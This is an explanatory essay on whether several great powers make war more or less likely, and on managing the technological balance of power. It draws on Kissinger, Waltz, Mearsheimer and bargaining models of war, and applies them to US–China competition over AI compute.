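# Great power stability under multipolarity and the management of the technological balance of power

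## The claim, its terms and its premises

Scholars of international relations have long asked why strong states sometimes stay at peace for decades and at other times fight ruinous wars. One answer is that peace among several strong states lasts only if someone watches how their relative strength is changing, above all in the technologies that decide military and economic power, and corrects a shift before it provokes a war or a reckless race. European statesmen practised something like this from the seventeenth century on. The American diplomat and scholar Henry Kissinger defended a version of it for much of his career, and in his last years he and several co-authors raised the same concerns about artificial intelligence (AI).

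### Powers, balances and leads

A *great power* is a state strong enough that the others must take it into account in any major war or settlement. The *polarity* of an international system is the number of great powers in it. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system two, and a multipolar system three or more. The Cold War is the usual example of bipolarity, and Europe in the decades after Napoleon's defeat, with its five major powers, is a standard example of multipolarity.

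Scholars disagree about how many poles the world has today, partly because the count depends on the kind of power being counted. In *Central Issues of American Foreign Policy* (1968), Kissinger described a world with two dominant military powers and many states that still acted independently in politics. AI in the mid-2020s looks somewhat similar. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Adam Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". By his figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. The European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to make the AI world multipolar, but Segal doubts that they can. It is therefore consistent to believe that world politics is multipolar and that AI is bipolar.

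Some writers use *balance of power* to mean whatever distribution of strength exists, others a roughly equal distribution, and others the policy of keeping strength roughly equal. Here, the *technological balance of power* means the relative strength of states, equal or not, in the technologies that decide military and economic power. *Parity* is rough equality in some measure, which always needs stating because two states can have equal numbers of nuclear warheads and very unequal numbers of advanced chips. *Preponderance* is a lead so large that no rival can hope to win a contest against the state that holds it. A *power shift* is a change in relative strength over a given time.

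People who want to manage the balance do not always say what distribution of power they want between parity and preponderance. Preventing any state from becoming dominant is a much weaker aim than keeping states equal, because states can be very unequal without any of them being dominant.

### What counts as stability

*Stability* has at least five meanings in arguments of this kind, and a policy can serve one of them at the expense of another.

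- The absence of war between great powers. This is what the word means below unless the text names another sense.
- The survival of the states in the system. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance among themselves in the late eighteenth century by carving up Poland, which disappeared from the map.
- The persistence of the structure, meaning that the number of poles stays the same. The Cold War structure collapsed around 1991, and one of its two poles dissolved, without a war between them.
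- Crisis stability, in which no side gains by striking first once a crisis has begun. Kissinger's 1968 essay describes how this can go wrong: with missiles that crews could fire in under ten minutes, a government that raised its alert level to show resolve might bring on the very attack it feared.
- Arms-race stability, in which no side gains by rushing to build. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other while racing for much of four decades.

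How stability is defined affects what counts as success. Alan Henrikson, in *Henry Kissinger, Geopolitics, and Globalization* (2003), observes that practitioners of equilibrium diplomacy generally seek stability or "order", and care less about peace if peace means that nobody relies on force. Someone managing the balance of power could therefore claim success despite many threats and lesser wars.

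### Where the view comes from

Kissinger traced the practice to the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. In *World Order* (2014), he writes that the states that made the peace needed neutral rules because none was strong enough to defeat the others. In his account, the balance among them arose by accident from Europe's divisions and later became a principle. He argues that any lasting order needs both rules that its members accept as legitimate and a balance of power that enforces restraint when the rules break down. "A balance of forces does not in itself secure peace," he writes, but if statesmen assemble and invoke it thoughtfully, it can make fundamental challenges rarer and less likely to succeed.

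In Henrikson's reading of Kissinger, the statesman's primary task is to maintain equilibrium. This implies "a constant assessment of balances of many kinds", including political balances inside countries as well as military and economic comparisons between them. Henrikson also notes a criticism of Kissinger's first book, which celebrated Klemens von Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister who helped to rebuild Europe's order after Napoleon. The historian Charles Webster objected in a review that the book unrealistically made Metternich seem to have foreseen and controlled everything. If statesmen like Metternich controlled events less than their admirers think, their record is weaker evidence that managing the balance of power works.

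The 1968 essay brought technology into the argument. Kissinger wrote that in earlier centuries a state could gain overwhelming superiority only by conquest, so statesmen who blocked large conquests would probably preserve the equilibrium too. With nuclear weapons, the decisive changes in power happened inside a state's own borders. In his example, China gained more real military power by acquiring nuclear weapons than it would have gained by conquering all of Southeast Asia. Weapons technology was turning over about every five years, and politicians argued about "superiority" and "parity" without a clear idea of what either meant in military terms. Deterrence, meanwhile, depended more on the opponent's estimate of a state's strength than on the strength itself.

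That essay also raises a problem for anyone who wants to revive nineteenth-century methods, because Kissinger listed "stable technology" among the conditions that had kept the nineteenth century stable and could not return. Those who maintained that equilibrium responded to changes with counteradjustments, but they rarely had to adjust to a rival that might double its strength without moving troops.

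His remarks on AI are more tentative than his reputation might suggest. He discussed it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021). He said that nuclear technology was large and countable, whereas AI was much less transparent. He also said that no country would accept another's monopoly in a major technology, and asked what relationship would give each side "some significant capacity, but not a dominant capacity". This comes close to a formula for a managed technological balance, but he was talking about commerce, he put it as a question that nobody had yet faced, and he wanted to prevent dominance rather than achieve equality. He added that a technological edge decides nothing by itself if its owner cannot explain what it is for.

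Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie (2024) go further on the danger in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that the order among nation-states has held partly because its members were inherently equal, and that a world of severe asymmetry, with some states adopting AI at the highest level and others not, would be far less predictable. For a remedy, they hope that AI itself might help to find settlements, which falls short of a programme to measure and correct the balance.

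Onni Aarne and James Petrie come closest to such a programme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on AI chips with a built-in processor that could let others check claims about what the chip has done and will do. One possible use they discuss is a *balance-of-power guarantee*, an assurance that AI development will not much change the relative strength of the major states. Another is a *sovereignty guarantee*, an assurance that a state's AI development will not threaten the security of others even if it pulls ahead. They call both "relatively radical, speculative ideas", but think radical measures may be necessary if the dynamics they fear turn out to be real.

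### Why AI seems to fit

Modern AI depends on *compute*, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run their models. Training a model means adjusting its many internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data, and running it means using it to answer questions or do work. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many people at the companies that build them believe in *scaling laws*, the finding that performance improves at predictable rates as models, datasets and computing power grow. If those laws continue to hold, a state with more chips, electricity and capital can expect better models. As Segal notes, other researchers are more sceptical, and unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress.

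Leads may also compound. A state with better models can use them to help find more efficient AI methods, which produce still better models and speed up the next round of research. Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025 that AI systems already appeared to be accelerating this kind of progress. An early lead could then grow until laggards had no practical way to catch up while the growth lasted, and it could extend to other technologies.

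Feedback widens the ratio between two states' capabilities only if it accelerates growth or makes the laggard fall further behind in time. Steady exponential growth preserves the ratio. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every year in two states and that one runs six months behind the other. The leader is then always about 1.4 times as capable. If progress speeds up so that capability doubles every three months, the same six-month lag makes the leader four times as capable. Even a large ratio matters for war only if it gives the leader a decisive advantage. The example that most worries Aarne and Petrie is technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents, a possibility that Kissinger and Graham Allison also raise in *The Path to AI Arms Control*.

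AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies build most of it. Segal contrasts roughly $3.3 billion of US government money for non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. Companies sell their AI systems around the world and understand them better than regulators do. A government that wanted to keep the technological balance stable would have to steer companies that are competing to get ahead.

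It is also hard to tell where each competitor stands. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect companies and countries to stop publishing their research, or even to publish deliberately misleading research. They recall that in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov worked out that the United States was building an atomic bomb because American and British papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing. Flyorov knew what he was looking for, but progress in AI is harder to judge because a larger model is not always better, strength in one area may imply little about strength in another, and a single breakthrough could reverse everyone's position. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expect frightened governments to put speed and secrecy ahead of safety.

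All of this suggests that the technological balance needs managing. It also makes the balance harder to manage, because the technology changes quickly, private companies own much of it, and the balance is hard to measure.

### The five premises

Laid end to end, the argument for managing the technological balance needs five things to be true.

1. Several powers matter. If AI remains a contest between the United States and China, the task shrinks to a bargain between two governments, which may be easier or harder than one among five. (See *How the number of great powers affects stability*.)
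2. Technology can shift their relative strength quickly. If it moves slowly, or if rivals copy each advance within months, ordinary diplomacy has time to adapt. (See *Measuring the balance of power in AI*.)
3. Quick or hidden shifts raise the risk of war or of reckless racing. The classic fear is *preventive war*, an attack that a state launches now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. (See *How unseen shifts in power can lead to war*.)
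4. Monitoring, meaning any observation of a rival's capabilities, with or without its consent, can reveal a shift in time. It has to be accurate enough to trust and early enough to act on, and the watching must not itself cause alarm. (See *When information about rivals helps and when it harms*, *Measuring the balance of power in AI* and *Checking what other states are doing in AI*.)
5. Means exist to correct the shift, and the states concerned will use them. (See *Past attempts to fix ratios between powers*, *Ways to correct or prevent a shift in the balance* and *Talks and warning channels between the powers*.)

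The last two premises depend on each other. Monitoring without correction could be worse than no monitoring, because a declining state would learn earlier and with more certainty that it is losing, and would have no peaceful remedy. Even if the means of correction exist, the leading state may be unwilling to accept it, because it bears most of the burden. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, if they can make one credible.

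Two other views compete with this one. Some people think a clear lead in military or technological strength is safer than parity, because nobody starts a contest they are sure to lose. In their view, a manager who closes the gap between the leader and its rivals may be creating the danger. Others think mutual restraint, meaning what states agree not to do and can show they are not doing, matters more than equality. Kissinger, who belongs to the equilibrium tradition, partly supports this second view by insisting on accepted rules, and the sovereignty guarantee is close to it.

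## How the number of great powers affects stability

Any proposal to manage a balance among several great powers raises the question of whether it is good to have several. American scholars of international politics disagreed about this in the 1960s. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer thought that peace became safer as the number of great powers rose above two, while Kenneth Waltz thought that two was the safest number. Decades of evidence have not settled the dispute, partly because there are so few historical cases. Much of the disagreement is about how allies behave and what a weaker third power can do to two stronger ones.

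### The case for more powers

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, tried to explain the older belief that wars become rarer and less intense as a system moves away from two poles. They began by counting the pairs among n powers, which number n(n − 1)/2, or 1 pair for two powers, 3 for three and 10 for five. Each pair has its own trade, quarrels and common interests, and these cut across one another. Britain might compete with France for colonies and still want French help against Germany. Governments have a reason to limit their quarrels when an opponent on one matter may be a partner on the next. Haas (1970) calls this the "interaction opportunity" hypothesis and singles out its reliance on crosscutting alliances.

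Deutsch and Singer also argued that having more great powers makes armed conflict less likely because a government can watch and plan against only so many rivals at once. If it divides its attention equally, each rival gets all of it in a two-power system, half in a three-power system and a quarter in a five-power system. They supposed that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two move towards armed conflict. If that minimum were 30 percent, five powers that divided their attention equally would all stay below it.

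More great powers also mean more pairs that could go to war, so the argument depends on how quickly the danger within each pair falls as attention is divided. In a five-power system, a state that divides its attention evenly gives each rival a quarter of what it would give its only rival in a two-power system. If danger falls in proportion to attention, each pair is a quarter as dangerous, but there are ten pairs instead of one, so the overall risk is about two and a half times as high. If danger depends on both sides' attention multiplied together, each pair is a sixteenth as dangerous, and the overall risk falls to about five-eighths of the two-power level. Whether more powers make war more or less likely therefore depends on an assumption that is very hard to test. Governments also do not divide their attention evenly, since a state frightened of one neighbour will concentrate on that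 neighbour however many other powers there are.

In Deutsch and Singer's model, even a multipolar system eventually destroys itself, because states disappear over time. They pointed to the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They still judged tight bipolar systems, those with two rigid camps, to be considerably less stable in both the short and the long run. They hoped a more multipolar world would provide time to find a better basis for order.

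### The case for two

Waltz argued the opposite in the same year, in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), and developed the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). With two great powers, each knows who threatens it and who has to respond. Each gains strength mainly through its own efforts, and gaining or losing an ally changes little. The United States could absorb the communist victory in China in 1949, whereas France before 1914 could not have absorbed the loss of Russia. Waltz (2000) restated the core of the argument, which is that uncertainty about relative capabilities multiplies as the number of powers grows, and that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate.

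Under bipolarity, each great power has a single rival, so everything that rival does seems to matter. *Back to Bipolarity* (Lind, 2024) quotes the political scientist Barry Posen, who calls bipolarity "a system of chronic overreaction". Waltz accepted that it encourages overreaction but thought miscalculation worse, because overreaction costs money and leads to limited wars, while miscalculation can cause a general one. The limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, so Waltz's argument defends bipolarity only if stability means the absence of war between great powers.

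It also assumes that each side can assess the other's internal efforts. A rival can assess steel output and tank divisions more easily than the quality of an AI model that a company has not released.

### Allies who drag and allies who wait

Waltz blamed multipolarity for two opposite mistakes. In *chain-ganging*, a state follows a reckless ally into war because it cannot survive the ally's defeat. His example was 1914, when the collapse of Austria-Hungary would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe. In *buck-passing*, a state leaves others to stop a threat. When Hitler's troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead against Germany.

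A theory that predicts both too much commitment to allies and too little gives governments little guidance. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, tried to fix this by adding leaders' beliefs about military technology. If leaders think attackers have the advantage, they expect quick wars with few losses and fear that an ally may fall before help arrives, so they commit themselves unconditionally. If they think defenders have the advantage, they expect a long war with heavy losses in which an ally can hold out alone for a while, so they wait. On this account, European leaders overrated the offensive before 1914 and the defensive before 1939, partly because of relations between armies and governments and partly because they had learned too much from formative experiences.

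*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War? (2011)*, an article in *International Studies Quarterly*, argues that the logic of chain-ganging, in which allies drag one another into war, is flawed and that the First World War is not a case of it. Allies often restrain one another, and Berlin urged Vienna on in July 1914, which makes it hard to argue that Vienna dragged a reluctant Germany into war. The case for buck-passing in the 1930s is stronger than the case for chain-ganging in 1914.

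Christensen and Snyder note that policymakers generally cannot choose how many great powers there are, but have somewhat more control over whether technology favours attack or defence and over what leaders believe about it. They therefore think efforts to manage the balance should focus on the technology and those beliefs.

### What three powers cannot all have

Arithmetic explains part of the difficulty with several powers. Let a, b and c be the strengths of powers A, B and C, and suppose for now that the stronger side always wins. A is safe against the other two together if a ≥ b + c, and B is safe in the same way if b ≥ a + c. Substituting the second condition into the first gives a ≥ a + 2c, so c ≤ 0. A and B can therefore both be safe against every coalition only if C has no strength.

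Three or more powers cannot each be at least as strong as all the others combined. Let S be the total strength of n powers. If each power matched the combined strength of the others, adding the n conditions would give S ≥ (n − 1)S, which is impossible when n is three or more. Two powers can meet the condition only if they are equally strong.

Parity offers less security among three powers than between two. If three states are equally strong, each faces odds of two to one when the others combine. Managing the balance of power to keep all three equal would therefore still leave each one exposed.

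Unequal strengths make some states more exposed than others. For example, three powers might have strengths of 40, 35 and 25 on an agreed scale that allows the strengths of different states to be added together.

| Power | Strength | The other two combined | Odds against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 1.5 to 1 |
| B | 35 | 65 | 1.9 to 1 |
| C | 25 | 75 | 3 to 1 |

Any two powers outweigh the third, so each is both a possible victim and a valuable partner. The last column also shows how much a defensive advantage would help. If attackers needed three times the defender's strength to win, all three powers would be safe at once. Among n equal powers, defence would have to be n − 1 times as effective as attack, or four times for five powers. A technology that favours defenders can therefore make every power safe at once, which no distribution of strength can do. This is one way to put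 numbers on Christensen and Snyder's advice.

Without such an advantage, the weakest state may still survive, because its enemies have reason to distrust each other. The central thesis of Niou, Ordeshook and Rose's (1989) game-theoretic book is that there are two kinds of stability. A system has *system stability* when no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has *resource stability* when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies are more vigorous than others. They add that resource instability can itself upset a system and lead to conflict.

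States can keep their sovereignty even when the distribution of resources among them is unstable. Suppose that A, B and C have strengths of 40, 35 and 25, and that A and B threaten to divide C between them. C can appease A by ceding 10 units to it, which leaves strengths of 50, 35 and 15. B and C together can now only match A, and B does not want to help A gain more, since A could then turn on B. C has lost two-fifths of its strength but kept its independence.

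Now suppose that nobody cedes anything, and that A develops a technology that multiplies its strength by 1.5. A rises to 60, equal to B and C combined. At a multiplier of 1.6 it reaches 64 and can defeat both together. A was already the strongest power, so the ranking does not change, but the only coalition that could stop A no longer can. Resource stability, as Niou and colleagues define it, has not failed, because A grew by its own efforts, but the sovereignty of B and C is now at risk.

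B needs to become only about 11 percent stronger, from 35 to 39, to restore the old check on A, because B and C together would then match A's 64. To equal A on its own, B would have to become 83 percent stronger. Preventing dominance therefore requires a much smaller increase in strength than creating parity, provided that B and C will act together.

That proviso matters a lot because coalitions lose strength to quarrels, distance and incompatible equipment, and each member may hope that the other will do the fighting. If B and C can use only 80 percent of their combined strength, they start with 48 against A's 40, and A can match them with a multiplier of 1.2. So a manager who measured each state's technology perfectly could still badly misjudge when the danger begins.

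Whether having three powers makes a system more or less stable depends on the kind of stability. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, examined whether powers survive in systems where whatever one gains, the others lose. He found that systems of two to five powers can be stable and that, contrary to Waltz, three is the most stable number in one well-defined sense.

In the standard bargaining model of war, two states with full information and the ability to keep their promises always have some deal that both prefer to war, because both lose something by fighting. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that this result depends on there being exactly two bargainers. With three, war can be an equilibrium even when all of them have full information and can keep their promises.

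A simple division problem helps show why stability is harder with three powers. Suppose three powers share something worth 100, and any two of them can take all of it from the third. If two agree to split it equally, the excluded power can offer one of them 60 to change sides, and the newly excluded power can then do the same. No division is safe from a better offer unless every pair already receives 100 between them, which would take a total of 150. The example leaves out the losses from war, and real alliances are harder to break. But it suggests that a settlement among three powers would need something besides a good distribution of strength to last.

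### What the record of wars shows

John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), sided with Waltz but added that some multipolar systems are much worse than others. In *balanced multipolarity*, no state has a real chance of dominating its region. In *unbalanced multipolarity*, one state has that chance, and the others' fear of it makes everyone more willing to take risks. Mearsheimer also argued that more pairs of states create more opportunities for war, the opposite of what Deutsch and Singer concluded from the same count of pairs.

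His evidence was the record of European wars involving a great power from 1792 to 1990. He found such wars under way in 35 of the 44 years of unbalanced multipolarity, 20 of the 109 years of balanced multipolarity and 1 of the 46 years of bipolarity. The three conflicts that drew in nearly all the great powers, the wars of Napoleon's era and the two world wars, all fell in unbalanced periods.

These differences are striking, but they rest on very few independent cases. A long war fills many years, so 35 war years are far fewer than 35 separate pieces of evidence. There was only one bipolar period, and multipolar Europe had comparably long periods without a war between great powers, lasting almost four decades after 1815 and 43 years after 1871. Knowing what happened in 1914 may also make it easier for scholars to see Germany as a potential hegemon from 1903.

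The choice of region and period also makes bipolarity look more stable. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. The Correlates of War project, whose conflict data are widely used, counts China as a major power from 1950, so by its classification this was a war between major powers during the bipolar era. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, gives the eighteenth-century rivalry between Britain and France as another case of bipolarity. The two countries fought four major wars between 1701 and 1783. Athens and Sparta, each leading its own bloc, fought for 27 years.

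Larger datasets have produced less agreement. Deutsch and Singer noted in their article that Singer was already gathering data on the question. He had founded the Correlates of War project the year before. In 1972 he, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared how concentrated capabilities were among the major powers with how much war those powers fought between 1820 and 1965. They found that less war went with a more even distribution in the nineteenth century but with a more concentrated one in the twentieth.

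Powell (1996) surveys later studies with conflicting results. Some find no significant relation between the distribution of power and the probability of war. Edward Mansfield found that war was least likely both when power was evenly distributed and when one side was preponderant. If he is right, war is more likely at the distributions in between, which a policy of moving from preponderance to parity would have to pass through. These studies measure how evenly states share power, which is related to the number of poles but distinct from it. For example, two systems with five great powers each can differ greatly in how equal those powers are.

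The Stimson Center's reading of the literature is more favourable to multipolarity than Mearsheimer's. It accepts that more wars occur in multipolar periods, but says that the extra ones are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers. That is possible, but the two world wars are strong evidence against taking much reassurance from it. The paper also gives the best reason to distrust all such comparisons, which is that most of recorded history was multipolar and there are few other systems to compare it with. Scholars also disagree about how to classify the same system. Three studies between them classify the system of 1919 as unipolar, balanced multipolar and unbalanced multipolar.

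The period before the Second World War raises a similar problem. Waltz treats it as multipolar, while Randall Schweller treats it as tripolar, with Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States as the poles. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, by Motin, calls Schweller's 1998 book the seminal study of tripolarity. If Schweller's classification is right, some of the evidence against multipolarity in general may be evidence against tripolarity in particular.

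Some of the dispute may also arise because Waltz counted strong states, while Deutsch and Singer worried about tight blocs. Europe in 1914 had at least five great powers, most of them sorted into two camps. It had the many uncertain relationships that Waltz warned of and few of the crosscutting ties that Deutsch and Singer relied on, so the war that followed is consistent with both theories. Several powers with loose and changing alignments might be safer than either two camps or alliances that have already hardened, but 1914 alone cannot show that.

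### What nuclear weapons change

Deutsch and Singer noted that their argument left out any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons, a large exception for an article from 1964. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability (1966)* described the resulting conflict between traditional theory and arms-control theory. Traditional theory held that a multipolar balance was more stable, other things being equal. Arms-control theorists generally thought that each additional independent nuclear power threatened stability, and that deterrence was inherently steadier between two powers than among several.

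Nuclear weapons weaken the argument that great powers are less likely to fight when their attention is divided among many rivals. A government once had to mobilise its army and prepare its people before it could fight a great power, which took sustained effort against a particular enemy. Nuclear missiles are always ready, so a rival can destroy a government's cities even when that government gives it little attention. Inattention might even make a mistake more likely.

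Nuclear weapons also make it less dangerous for a state to face a stronger coalition. A state that could still retaliate after any attack does not need to match the combined strength of its enemies. Three attackers have three times the forces of one, but each still stands to lose its own cities. In the terms used above, this is like an enormous advantage for the defender, and it makes small differences in strength matter much less. Technology that could find or disable a rival's retaliatory forces would make the combined strength of a coalition matter again.

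Lind observes that great powers still compete, although scholars expected nuclear weapons to dampen competition. Waltz maintained in 2000 that neither new weapons nor changes in polarity had transformed international politics. The main problem with the historical evidence is that nearly all the bipolar years in Mearsheimer's count were also nuclear years, so his figures cannot separate the effect of having two great powers from the effect of nuclear weapons. There has never been a bipolar system of industrial great powers without nuclear weapons to compare with the Cold War.

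### How many there are now

Lind and the Stimson Center reach opposite conclusions about the present, mainly because they set different requirements for being a great power. Lind uses an agreed list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990 to test which common measures of power correctly identify those states, and how much of each a great power typically had. The thresholds are low compared with the leading state. Some great powers had only a quarter or a third of the leader's gross domestic product (GDP), and the Soviet Union at its peak had about 44 percent of America's.

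On these measures China is well above a typical past great power, and on most of them it exceeds the Soviet Union at its height. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but seem unlikely to build the military power to match. India and Russia are near the economic thresholds but far below the military spending threshold. Lind concludes that the world is bipolar.

For anyone who wants to keep the peace through parity, her finding means that the size of the economic gap is a poor guide to whether the weaker state will give up the contest. States with a third of the leader's economy competed with it for decades. Whether China overtakes the United States may therefore matter less than people suppose.

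The Stimson Center looks at a wider range of data, gives more weight to economic gains by middle powers, and finds "unbalanced multipolarity", meaning several powers with a few clearly in the lead. This is a looser definition than Mearsheimer's. It argues that power is spreading to capable states that will shape events without aligning with Washington or Beijing. It also reviews how much the results depend on the measure of power used. The widely used index from the Correlates of War project includes steel production and population, which suit mid-twentieth-century warfare better than modern forces. Total GDP counts a large population as an asset without subtracting the cost of feeding and training it, so the political scientist Michael Beckley prefers to multiply GDP by GDP per person.

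Lind's argument about definitions is stronger. The Stimson Center itself quotes Schweller's view that a top-rank state needs "a complete portfolio of power capabilities", and most middle powers lack one. A third camp denies that American primacy has ended. William Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks hold that the world is neither bipolar nor multipolar, and Wohlforth has argued that one dominant state discourages challengers because its lead is so obvious. Other scholars fear that such a state will use force freely against smaller ones.

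A state can still matter to the management of a balance without being a great power. Suppose two leading powers have strengths of 45 and 40, and a third state has 15. Whichever side the third state joins will be the stronger. If the leaders have 60 and 25 instead, the third state cannot change which side is stronger. The importance of India or the European Union therefore depends on the gap between the United States and China as well as on its own size, and it can change even if India or the European Union does nothing. It also depends on what is measured. On Segal's figures, the United States outweighed all other countries combined in AI chip clusters, so no coalition of them could have matched it.

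## How unseen shifts in power can lead to war

Political scientists have disputed for more than sixty years whether rough equality between rivals is safe and whether sudden change is dangerous. People who want to manage the technological balance usually assume both. Some scholars think great wars start when a weaker state catches up. Others have worked out when a change in strength leaves two governments with no bargain both will accept, and why changes that a rival cannot see clearly are especially dangerous.

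### Whether parity is safe

The traditional argument that parity prevents war is that a government attacks when it expects to win with acceptable losses, and neither of two equal states can expect that. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski rejected this reasoning in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler tested an alternative in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their *power transition theory*, a dominant state has set most of the international rules and gains most from them. Much weaker states cannot challenge it, and states that are content with the rules do not want to. The danger comes when a dissatisfied state catches up with the dominant one and begins to pass it.

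Organski and Kugler measured strength by gross national product and found that the strongest states had fought major wars against each other only when one was overtaking another, and then only about half the time. They had few cases, and their theory depends heavily on whether a state is "dissatisfied", which is easier to judge afterwards than in advance. For example, the United States overtook Britain without a war, which the theory can explain by calling the United States satisfied.

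Robert Powell argued in 1996 and in his book *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) that neither side had the whole answer. In his model, the risk of war depends on the mismatch between the distribution of power and the distribution of benefits. Suppose a state holds 30 percent of a disputed territory. It has a 50 percent chance of winning a war for all of it, and its losses from fighting would equal 10 percent of the territory's value. War is worth 40 percent of the territory to it on average, more than the 30 percent it has. If it already held half the territory, it would have no reason to fight. Likewise, two states with 80 and 20 percent of the strength would have no reason to fight if they held 80 and 20 percent of the territory.

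A mismatch between power and benefits does not make war certain, because the better-off state can concede something. In Powell's model, that state does not know how much its opponent minds the costs of war, so it may offer too little, and the risk of this grows with the mismatch. Bringing a weaker power up to technological parity could therefore create a danger where none existed, if that power still had a smaller share of territory, markets and influence. Anyone who managed the balance of power would also have to manage how these benefits were distributed.

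### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Concessions can fix an existing mismatch. But they may not be enough when strength is changing quickly, because the rising state would need to make a promise about the future that its rival has no reason to believe.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why two governments ever fight if, as in the bargaining model from the last section, some deal would suit both better than war. They might miss that deal because each hides or exaggerates its strength to get better terms. They might also see a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Fearon called this a *commitment problem*, and it can cause a war even if nobody has misjudged anything.

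Germany before the First World War is a common example. Its generals feared that Russia's military expansion, due to be completed in 1917, would make Russia too strong to beat. The Tsar could have promised in 1914 not to exploit that strength, but nobody could have held him to the promise three years later.

In the general argument, a declining state can fight now, while it is still strong, or accept peace and bargain later from a weaker position. The rising state would prefer peace and promises to be generous later. But once it is stronger, it will be able to get more by threatening war, and no higher authority will stop it. The declining state expects this, so it ignores the promise and considers only what its rival can hand over today. If that does not cover the coming loss, it attacks.

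A two-period version gives an exact condition. Suppose that the two states divide something worth 1 in each period and that a war now would settle both periods. Let p be the declining state's average share if it fights now, before counting costs, and p′ its share if it waits and fights in the next period. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next period. It attacks if

δ(p − p′) > (1 − p) + c.

The left side is the value of the strength that the declining state is about to lose. On the right, 1 − p is the most that the rival could add to the declining state's share today, and c is the cost of fighting, which combines the declining state's cost now with the rival's discounted cost later. With δ = 0.9, p = 0.8 and c = 0.1, the right side is 0.3. A fall in p from 0.8 to 0.7 is worth 0.09, so the two states can bargain over it. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is worth 0.54, and no concession today can make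 up for it. The largest fall they can bargain over is about 0.33, which would take p from 0.8 to about 0.47.

Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of breakdown that scholars had treated separately. He stressed that the shift in power has to be fast as well as large to cause a breakdown. If the same decline takes longer, the rising state can spread the concessions needed for peace over a longer period.

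### When arming is a choice

In these arguments, the shift in power simply happens, and both governments see it coming. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, study shifts that a state causes by choosing to arm and that its rival may not notice.

Economies rarely grow fast enough to overturn a balance of power within a year, but governments can choose to enlarge their forces much faster. A rival can try to deter this by threatening to attack if it sees a state arming. Debs and Monteiro model this idea with two states, a deterrer (D) and a target (T), that divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. The first period has four steps.

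1. T decides whether to pay an investment cost, k, for new weapons.
2. D receives a signal. If T has armed, D detects it with probability d and otherwise sees nothing. If T has not armed, D always sees nothing.
3. D attacks or offers T a share.
4. T accepts the share or fights.

The new weapons become usable only in the second period, and only if D has not attacked in the first. The model depends on this delay, which gives D a chance to stop a shift that has begun but not yet taken effect.

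Let g be the rise in T's share that the new weapons would bring. That gain is worth δg today, and the outcome depends on how δg compares with two thresholds.

- If δg is no larger than k, the weapons are not worth their price. T does not arm, and there is peace.
- If δg is larger than k but no larger than c, the weapons are worth buying but not worth a war. Here c is what the two sides together would lose by fighting in the first period. T arms, D puts up with it, and there is peace.
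- If δg is larger than both, T would like to arm and D would attack if it knew. The outcome then depends on how well D can see.

With perfect observation, T knows that arming would bring an attack and no gain, so it does not arm. Peace holds even though the possible shift is large enough to be worth a war. Weaker observation can also keep the peace, provided that

(1 − d)δg ≤ k.

The left side is T's expected gain from arming in the hope that D does not notice. If this exceeds the cost of the weapons, there is no stable outcome in which T always arms or never arms. If D expected T never to arm, it would relax, and T would then arm. If D expected T always to arm, it would always attack, so T would not buy the weapons. T therefore arms some of the time, and D sometimes attacks without having seen anything. Some of these attacks happen when T was not arming, and Debs and Monteiro call the resulting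 wars mistaken, although D reasoned correctly from what it knew.

### A small shift and a large one

Suppose that the future has a weight of 0.9, that arming costs 0.05 and that war costs 0.15. If new weapons would raise T's share from 0.2 to 0.3, the gain is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This is more than arming costs and less than war costs, so T arms and D tolerates it, whether or not D can see what T is doing.

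If the weapons would raise T's share from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is worth 0.36, which is above both thresholds. Peace now requires that (1 − d) × 0.36 be at most 0.05, so D must have at least an 86 percent chance of detecting that T is arming. The table applies the formulas in the appendix to *Known Unknowns* to four levels of detection.

| Chance that D detects arming | Chance that T arms | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
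|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 84% | 52% |
| 50% | 59% | 80% | 37% |
| 80% | 78% | 74% | 9% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | none |

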